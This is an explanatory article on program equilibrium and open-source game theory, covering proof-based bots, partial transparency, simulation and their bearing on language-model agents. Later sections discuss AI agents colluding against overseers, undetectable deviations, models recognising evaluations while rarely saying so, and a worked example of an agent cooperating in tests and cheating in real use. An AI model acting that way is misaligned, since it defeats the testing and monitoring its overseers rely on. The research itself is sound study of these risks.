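Critch and colleagues also studied a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which seems more cooperative than FairBot. It defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and it never exploits a cooperator. But two CUPODs with large search limits defect against each other.

Löb's theorem explains this result too. Let P now be "both CUPODs defect". If P has a short enough proof, each CUPOD finds it and defects, so P is true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Each CUPOD then finds a proof that the other will defect, and defects.

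These results depend on which action needs a proof. Critch and colleagues also examined programs that try to prove how the opponent's action depends on their own, and the same pattern appeared:

| Rule | Two copies with large search limits |
|---|---|
| Cooperate only if it proves that the other cooperates (FairBot, or DUPOC) | Both cooperate |
| Defect only if it proves that the other defects (CUPOD) | Both defect |
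| Cooperate only if it proves that "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" | Both cooperate |
| Defect only if it proves that "if I cooperate, the other defects" | Both defect |

A program can cooperate without a proof that the other is certain to do so. In one variant, a program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q* itself. When two copies of this program meet, they both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, so at least 90% of the time when *q* is 95%.

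Greater powers of analysis can harm CUPOD. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and loses. Two CUPODs with this limit would also cooperate with each other, because neither could prove anything. Raising the limit protects CUPOD from the defector but stops it from cooperating with its own copy.

Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they opened their records to each other, each might become confident that the other would defect, and both would then defect. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to consider first adopting FairBot's rule of cooperating once they know that the other side will. This is an analogy,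 since no organisation searches through every possible proof. But it illustrates how the effect of more information depends on what an agent does when it is unsure, which the general case for transparency leaves out.

Predicting the outcome of such encounters is difficult even when the programs are very short. Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using proofs checked by the computer program Lean.

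### What carries over to neural networks

A language model is a neural network made up of a fairly short program and billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has both has the model's complete code, which is what a program game requires, but they may not be able to use it as the theory assumes.

CliqueBot's test is easy to apply, because a computer can check whether two files of weights are identical. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the software around it, so the comparison would have to cover those too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that a program game could treat the written instructions as the programs and have language models interpret them. Two agents with the same model and instructions could then recognise each other as copies. Agents from different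 companies would rarely match, however, and an agent's instructions may contain things its owner wants to hide, such as the highest price it is allowed to pay.

FairBot's method is much harder to use with large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. In ordinary code, a single line may settle whether a program cooperates, so a proof can focus on that line. A network's decision depends on billions of calculations, and a proof about its future behaviour would have to cover every conversation it might have. If two such agents followed FairBot's rule and found no proofs, they would defect against each other even if both were willing to cooperate. They would cooperate under CUPOD's rule, but a disguised defector could exploit them. Cooper and colleagues turn instead to programs that run their opponents' code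 to see what it does, which doesn't require understanding it.

An agent may also fail to learn a cooperative program that a designer could write. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the theory of program equilibrium assumes rational designers who choose which programs to submit. It doesn't explain how an agent should reason or learn for itself. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error did not reach cooperative equilibria, even though they were transparent to each other.

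### Language models that write and read programs

A language model is opaque, but it could write a short program to act in its place. Its counterpart could then read the program without needing to understand the model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can read such programs and examined what they write when they play against each other.

The reading test used 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying only on descriptive names. Some weaker models needed to reason before answering. Mistral Small scored 40.2% when it answered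 at once and 79.7% when it worked through the code first. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Newer models would probably do better, but even these scores could support some cooperation. Suppose a model's predictions of cooperation are right 88% of the time. That is well above the one-third chance that makes cooperation worthwhile in the standard game, but below the 90% needed when misplaced cooperation lowers the payoff by 18. The test was also easier than a real encounter in one respect, because the programs weren't written to fool a language model.

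In the playing experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Each pair played ten matches, and before writing a new program, each agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous match. The researchers ran this ten-match series ten times for each pairing. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped, including misleading code.

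Agents of all three kinds generally scored best against the cooperative ones. The other agents exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs, while deceptive agents most often tried to exploit weaknesses. Only the deceptive agents made much use of feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. A language model identified these feints with the help of each agent's written description of its strategy, which opponents never saw, so the results don't show how well an opponent could spot a feint from the code alone.

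Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to model a population in which successful types of agent become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over whatever the starting mix. Access to source code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperation would persist.

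It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Each match of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ten rounds, so the programs could reward and punish each other for earlier moves without reading code. They analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that copied the opponent's last action. The experiment shows that language models can write conditional strategies and adapt to code they have read, but it is weak evidence that they would reach a program equilibrium in a game played only once.

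Programs for the Coin Game mostly became more complicated from match to match, while those for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler. Programs for real negotiations might also become more complicated, which would make them harder for a counterpart to check. The counterpart would also need proof that the program it had read was the one running.

### How far interpretability had come by December 2026

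If a neural network makes an agent's decisions, others can predict them from the agent's code only by understanding what the weights do. Interpretability researchers seek this understanding, but two leading teams have moved away from pursuing a complete account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to concentrate on solving practical problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team, which had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

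Partial readings of a network have become more useful. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal states into text people can read. Another technique, the J-lens, picks out concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that removes some of the original's noise and filters out spurious words.

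The need for such tools is growing because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. An agent that could read all of its counterpart's written reasoning might still miss the reasoning that determined whether the counterpart kept a deal.

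Anthropic's researchers are also better placed than a bargaining partner would be, because they study their own company's models with full access and as much time as they choose to spend. The partner would have to rely on readings from a model whose owner gains if the readings look reassuring, and who might have trained the model to produce such readings. The partner would also need to predict what the model will do later in the deal, but a reading of the model's internal states describes what it is representing now.

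## How much an agent must reveal for cooperation to hold

Agents rarely see each other's complete code, but they often know something about each other. One may know which company built the other, how it performed in tests, or what a partial reading of its internal states showed. Although one early result seemed to show that the slightest imperfection in transparency would ruin cooperation, several lines of theory suggest that partial transparency can support it.

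### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied games in which one player, the leader, moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give a version with simple payoffs, and it can describe two firms deciding how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

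| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with moderate production whatever the follower does, so both produce a moderate amount and each get a payoff of 1. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader produces a lot, because the follower's best reply is then to produce little, and the leader gets 2.

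Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 1% of the time, and both firms expect the leader to produce a lot. A follower who is sure of this will treat any contrary observation as an error and produce little whatever it sees. But then the leader can get 3 by switching to moderate production, so the expectation cannot hold. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, both get 1, as if the follower had seen nothing. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

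Small costs of observation can have the same effect as small errors. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay a little to observe the leader's move, the payoffs are the same as if it could not observe the move. A follower that already knows what it would see has no reason to pay to look. This is a problem for verification too, since reading code or testing an agent takes time and money.

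Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the original outcome. In the example, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. When the follower sees moderate production, a rare exception and a misreading of the usual move are equally likely, so neither reply is better. The follower responds with moderate production about 51% of the time, which is just enough to deter the leader from switching. The leader gets 1.99 on average. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that with Bagwell's own payoffs, such an equilibrium exists as long as the follower's observation is at least 75% accurate.

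Theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium players would reach. Oechssler and Schlag modelled populations that learn or imitate, and found that the commitment could end up worthless under nearly all the processes they studied. But in the laboratory, most people still made the commitment. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. By the last round, 19 of 20 leaders made the commitment when the noise was 1%, and 14 of 20 did so when it was 10%. Noise therefore seems less destructive than Bagwell's result suggests, at least for experienced players. The result does identify a weakness, though, because nothing penalises a follower for ignoring what it sees.

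### Cooperating with similar agents

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, describe a setting where a player does worse by ignoring the signal. Each player submits a policy, a rule for choosing an action. Before acting, each policy receives this signal, a single number that measures how different the two policies are. A simple policy cooperates if the number is no higher than some threshold and otherwise defects. A mediator might provide the number, or agents might estimate their similarity from a shared code base.

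In one of their examples, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and both set a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and get 2.

Row might lower its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is then 0.1, so Row cooperates 80% of the time and Column 90%. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other gains 3, so Row gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than before. If Row raises its threshold to 1.1 instead, it always cooperates but Column still does so only 90% of the time, so Row gets 1.7, which is also less than before.

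Both players always cooperate here, even when the error is ten times as large as the gap. In Bagwell's game, the follower could ignore its observations without the leader noticing, but here the number measures the players' policies, so a player who stops responding to it changes what the other player sees.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number, if it suitably measures how much the players' policies differ, can support every outcome that full access to code can. The number can be as simple as 0 if both players have submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, with each policy punishing the other player when it receives a 1. If the number never changes, the players are left with the ordinary game. Whoever computes the number may need to see both programs, and the players must trust the result.

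A coarse signal can also rule out unfair bargains. Agents that read each other's code can enforce a deal that gives Row 2.6 and Column 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a signal that measures how different the agents' policies are. They prove that, in a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies and reveals little about policies that are very different. If the payoffs were unequal, the player with the lower payoff could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

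Agents may not find these equilibria by themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect. When the networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, all 26 runs ended in mutual defection. An agent benefits from cooperating only with similar agents only when the other agent already does the same. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average score was −2.77. These networks had cooperated almost fully before they adapted to each other, so adapting reduced their cooperation.

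### When a decision might leak

An agent may also cooperate because it fears that a decision to defect would leak. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players translucent if each believes that changing its strategy might lead the other to change too. In the paper's example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each must discuss its decision with its board, so the other firm may hear of it and respond.

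Halpern and Pass give an example with the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Suppose Row believes that if it decided to defect, Column would find out with probability *e* and defect as well. Defecting then brings Row 3(1 − *e*) on average, and cooperating brings 2, so Row should cooperate if *e* is above one third. They remark that two countries might therefore benefit from spying on each other.

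Neither player needs to know the other's program, but the leak must come early enough for the other player to respond. The theory also relies on what each player believes would happen, and those beliefs may be wrong. Without further assumptions about them, the theory rules out very little. Halpern and Pass show that it rules out a strategy only if the strategy's best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating could bring as much as 2 and defecting as little as 0, so the theory allows cooperation as well as defection.

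*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) argues that people often cooperate in experiments where defecting would earn them more money because they believe their intentions may leak to the other player. They may worry, for example, that the other player will sense their guilt. An AI agent's intentions would have to leak in some other way, perhaps through its written reasoning.

### Signals about the other's program

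Duclaux and colleagues developed a more general account of partial transparency. They ask when AI agents might cooperate against the people overseeing them, so the cooperation they model may be undesirable, but the same mathematics applies whether or not it is.

In their model, each program receives a belief about the other player's program, which is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. The belief depends on which program the other player submitted. The players have full transparency if the belief always gives that program a probability of 100%, and no transparency if the belief is the same whatever the other player submits.

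A program also needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level between 0 and 1. The program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level.

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose it has a caution level of 0.8 and believes there is a 50% chance that its opponent is another FairBot, a 35% chance that it is a program that always cooperates, and a 15% chance that it is one that always defects. FairBot would cooperate with either of the first two, and their combined probability of 85% is above 0.8, so it cooperates. If the opponent is the defector, FairBot gets −1, which could never happen when it could read the opponent's code.

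### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about when signals make no difference. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with another that takes whatever action the player wants and produces the same signal. If both players have undetectable deviations, the game's equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without signals. (The theorem covers equilibria in which players don't randomise.)

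Suppose two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma both cooperate. Row replaces its program with one that defects but gives Column's program the same input as before. Column's program still cooperates, so Row gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

One player with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only Row has them, Row will defect in any equilibrium the theorem covers, and Column then does best to defect too. So an agent that opens itself to inspection gains no cooperation from a counterpart that can still cheat undetected.

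Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a player's only evidence about a program is how it behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs without being detected. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test, and some AI systems can recognise tests.

### Eight programs with full transparency

To measure how cooperation changes with transparency, Duclaux and colleagues used a library of eight programs and the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as here.

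| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
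| FairBot (DupocBot in the paper) | Cooperates only if it proves that the opponent will cooperate |
| CUPOD | Defects only if it proves that the opponent will defect |

They first had to work out what each pair of programs does, including FairBot and CUPOD, a pairing that Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. The solution uses a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD. The same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length, because the proof system treats the two actions alike. So FairBot and CUPOD must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1, however long the two programs search for proofs.

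With full transparency, the library has three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and each get 2. In the second, both always defect and each get 0. The third has a single equilibrium, where each player chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average. FairBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each uses it with probability at least 1/9.

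Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs become more common when they earn more than average. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures of programs and reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. When they added two programs to the library, one designed to defect only against FairBot and the other only against CUPOD, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

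### A sharp threshold

Duclaux and colleagues then reduced the transparency. Behavioural signals lead a program to give more weight to candidate programs that act like the opponent's real one, while code-based signals favour candidates with similar source code. Transparency is measured as the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a signal that provides as much information as one and a half of those answers has a transparency of 0.5.

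At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Other caution levels have similar thresholds, and more cautious programs need more transparency:

| Caution level | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, behavioural signals | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, code-based signals |
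|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sharpness probably comes from the programs' decision rule. As transparency increases, the total probability FairBot assigns to acceptable opponents changes gradually, but FairBot switches its action abruptly when that total reaches its caution level. Agents whose willingness to cooperate rose smoothly with their confidence might show no sudden jump.

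The table also shows that the amount of information is a poor guide to whether cooperation will hold. At a transparency of 0.5 and a caution level of 0.8, behavioural signals support full cooperation but code-based signals do not. At a transparency of 0.4 and a caution level of 0.7, the reverse is true.

Suppose each of the eight programs had a twin that always defects, and a signal revealed which pair the opponent's program came from but not which of the two it was. The signal would provide three of the four yes-or-no answers needed to identify one of the 16 programs, so its transparency would be 0.75. Yet it would support no cooperation, because any player could switch to the defecting twin without being detected.

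Suppose a signal for the original eight programs revealed only whether the opponent's program is one of the three that FairBot cooperates with. Its transparency would be about 0.32. Two FairBots could still cooperate, even at a caution level of 1, because any program that defected against FairBot would be outside that group, and FairBot would defect in return. In the experiments, a caution level of 1 required full transparency only because the weaker signals never completely ruled out any program, including DefectBot.

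An agent therefore has to reveal how it will act towards its counterpart. It can keep the rest of its code private, as long as nothing in the hidden code can change that action.

### Why more transparency may not always help

All these thresholds come from one game and eight very short programs, with caution levels that the researchers chose. The signals were also reliable, because the researchers based them on the program each player had actually submitted. Agents built on language models would have to gather their own evidence about each other, and a deceptive agent could try to distort it.

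Duclaux and colleagues have no general proof that more transparency leads to more cooperation. A more informative signal makes cheating easier to detect, but it also changes what the programs receive, which may change how they act. Even in their main experiments, a little cooperation appeared and then disappeared as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.13 to 0.15, the populations never settled, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. At slightly higher transparency, the populations returned to mutual defection and stayed there until transparency reached the threshold of 0.48.

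The single threshold also depends on an unsettled question in logic. FairBot's behaviour towards DBot and EBot depends on whether certain proofs exist within its search limit, and nobody knows whether they do. The main results assume they don't. If they do, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency. But for the more cautious programs, fully cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as it rises further.

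## Simulating another agent instead of reading it

An agent that can run a copy of its counterpart can watch what the copy does, which is more direct evidence than any of these signals. The agent doesn't need a proof or any understanding of the code, so the method could in principle work on a neural network as well as on a ten-line script.

### Two programs that run each other

The obvious way to simulate another agent is to run its program, but if both agents do this, neither program finishes. Suppose Row's program runs Column's program to check whether it will cooperate. To make the same check, Column's program runs Row's, which runs Column's again, and so on.

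Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version with ε set to 1%.

When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain of simulations. The chain therefore contains 1/ε runs on average, or 100 when ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the real encounter, so both players always cooperate. The outcome depends on the outright action, so two programs that defected outright with probability ε and otherwise copied each other would always defect.

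If Row submits a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, Column's program cooperates only when it does so without simulating Row, which happens with probability ε. Row therefore gets 3ε on average. Row would have got 2 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 2/3. With ε at 1%, Row gets 0.03 on average and Column loses 0.01.

Row doesn't gain from occasional cheating either. If Row's program cooperates with probability *c*, Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. Row then gets 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c* on average, which is highest when *c* is 1. This calculation assumes that Row's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real encounter.

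Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation treats two programs the same if they behave the same, so comments and the choice of programming language make no difference. The drawback is computing time. A lower ε reduces what a defector can take but lengthens the chain of simulations, and each run might be an entire negotiation.

### What simulation can and cannot sustain

Oesterheld's method fails when a program has to simulate two opponents. Each simulated opponent simulates two more, so the simulations multiply faster than the random stops can end them. If ε, the chance of a random stop, is 1%, the process has only about a 1% chance of ever finishing.

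Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, with numbers removed from the start of the list. Every simulated program then has a lower count than the program running it, so the process must end. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game in which a simulated program can't determine how many rounds will follow its own.

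With this shared list, such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat point, including payoffs that require a joint lottery. This is close to Tennenholtz's result for programs that compare texts, but the players no longer have to submit identical text. The programs need to store their results, because if they repeat every calculation, the expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

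Without shared random numbers, simulation can sustain fewer outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. The first pirate can get 14 by defecting. Any two pirates who each hire a lawyer can enforce a split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two programs each see this in their own simulations three-quarters of the time, but not necessarily on the same occasions, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then gets 10.75 on average instead of 10. If the other two punish by defecting themselves, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Programs that compare texts can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers, but Cooper and colleagues prove that programs which learn about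 one another only through simulation can't.

The limitation disappears in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far is one of these, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Like code-reading, simulation can therefore sustain mutual cooperation in this game, but also very unequal bargains.

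### When only one side can look, and looking costs money

A company may let customers test its agent without being able to test them in return. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a customer, Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split. But the company could have told it to steal everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and learn whether it will cooperate or steal.

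| | AI cooperates | AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates, then trusts it only if it cooperates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects theft and walks away. With it, she still can't count on checking every time and always finding an honest AI. If the AI were always honest, she would save the $7,000 and trust it without checking, and the company would then do better by stealing.

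The game has an equilibrium in which Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while 7% of the time the company tells the AI to steal. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away. But the old equilibrium, in which she expects theft and doesn't simulate, still exists.

Making simulation cheaper doesn't lead Alice to check more often. If the cost fell to $1,000, she would still check five times in six, which is just enough to make the company indifferent between honesty and theft. The company would steal only 1% of the time, because stealing more often would make checking worth more than it cost.

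Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to its best action, so that the only obstacle is a lack of trust in that player. Then, except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

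Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, and the first then protects its share with a password. If the second could simulate the first, it could learn the password and take the money. The first would foresee this and refuse the project, so neither would earn the 100.

The ability to simulate can even hurt the player who has it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver can see what the other will do, the other's best plan is never to swerve. Kovařík and colleagues show that in games like this, simulation removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator when a subsidy more than covers its cost. They also prove that determining whether simulation will help is computationally hard in general.

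### Agents that behave at random

In these examples, simulation reveals exactly what the other agent will do, including the outcome of any random choice. A real agent might use a source of randomness that nobody else can predict, and simulating it would then reveal only how likely it is to cooperate. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) found that this unpredictability can destroy the benefit of simulation.

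In one version of the investment game, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if she trusts Bob's AI and it cooperates. She loses $100,000 if it steals, and simulating it costs her $2,000. Suppose the AI cooperates every time. Bob could make it steal 1% of the time, and Alice would still find it worth trusting after simulating it. Bob can keep raising the rate of theft until the AI cooperates only about five times in six. Trusting it then brings Alice almost nothing on average, so she can't recover the $2,000. She stops simulating and doesn't trust the AI, as she would have done if simulation were impossible.

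Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partly trust the AI. Suppose she can choose a safer option in which she and Bob each gain only $10,000 if the AI cooperates, but she loses only $25,000 if it steals. She will switch to this option if the AI cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Bob makes more when she trusts the AI fully, so he mostly keeps its cooperation rate just above that level. Alice then expects to gain nearly $6,000 before paying for the simulation, and both players are better off.

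Another remedy is for the simulator to be stricter than its immediate interests require. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one player has $3 and can send it to another, for whom it doubles to $6. The recipient can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the sender's program simulates the recipient once and sends the money only if the copy returns the $4. A recipient that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes three-quarters of these trials. It gets $2.25 on average, more than the $2 it would get by always returning the $4. If the sender's program instead runs two separate trials and sends the money only if the copy returns the $4 in both, the same recipient averages only about $1.69, and no other rate of cheating earns it more than $2.

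The sender's program must refuse after one bad trial, even if the recipient is fair often enough to be worth the risk. Alice isn't bound by such a rule, so once she has paid to look, she trusts any AI that will probably make her money on average, and Bob exploits this.

Randomness can also help by protecting secrets. If a simulation reveals only probabilities, the partner in the password example can choose a password at random and keep it safe. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games this less informative kind of simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, while exact simulation does not.

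### Watching a simulation together

Two agents could also watch a single simulation of their encounter before acting. This doesn't help if the simulated agents don't see a simulation themselves, because agents that have seen one would know they are real, and each would defect.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the device won't run another simulation. The agents at the bottom act first, those above them see the result, and only the actions of the real agents at the top count.

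Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. An agent can't tell whether it is real or being simulated by agents a level above. With a 1% chance of refusal, it is real with probability 1%. If it is real, defecting earns it 1 more. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and also defect, so the real agent gets 0 instead of 2. Defecting therefore lowers the real agent's payoff by an average of 1.97 (0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97).

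Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. Cooperation can therefore survive in a one-time encounter, but unfair deals can too, such as one where an agent must accept exploitation at every tenth level. Kovarik and colleagues expect the arrangement to help in practice because each party would have to agree to use it, and so could refuse a deal worse than what it already had.

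A known limit on the number of simulations would ruin cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that had seen the maximum number would know they were real, and would defect. Agents one level below could not change that decision, so they would defect too, and the same reasoning would apply at every lower level.

### Whether an agent can recognise a simulation

All these results require an agent to behave in a simulation as it would in the real encounter. The usual way to ensure this is to make the two indistinguishable to the agent, which is possible for simple agents. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each want to give more to a charity if the other does. Each gives a trusted third party a short program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation. The third party runs the nested simulations and pays whatever the top-level programs output. Because the programs receive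 only numbers, they cannot distinguish a simulated run from the real one. If the agents instead had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

Agents built on language models usually work in such richer settings. Researchers have found that these models can often recognise a test, an ability they call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and often understood their exact purpose.

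Later models recognise tests more often and mention it less. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems had weakened.

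The theory requires that a model be unable to tell tests from real work. A model that suspects a test just as often in real work as in tests meets this requirement, so frequent recognition of tests doesn't by itself show that simulation has failed. The danger is a model that suspects a test mainly when there is one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma can show the difference. Suppose a dishonest agent cooperates when it thinks it is in a simulation and defects otherwise. It thinks so in a fraction *r* of simulations and a fraction *f* of real encounters. Against Oesterheld's program with a very small ε, it gets about 3*r* − *f*, while an honest agent gets 2. If *r* and *f* are both 0.96, the dishonest agent gets 1.92 and would do better to be honest. If *r* is 0.96 but *f* is 0.5, it gets 2.38 and does better by cheating. An agent that always recognised simulations and never mistook a real encounter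 for one could cheat undetectably, and cooperation would collapse.

There is some evidence that models distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal states of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. For all six, the separation scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal states therefore contain information about the difference, but this doesn't show that the models act on it.

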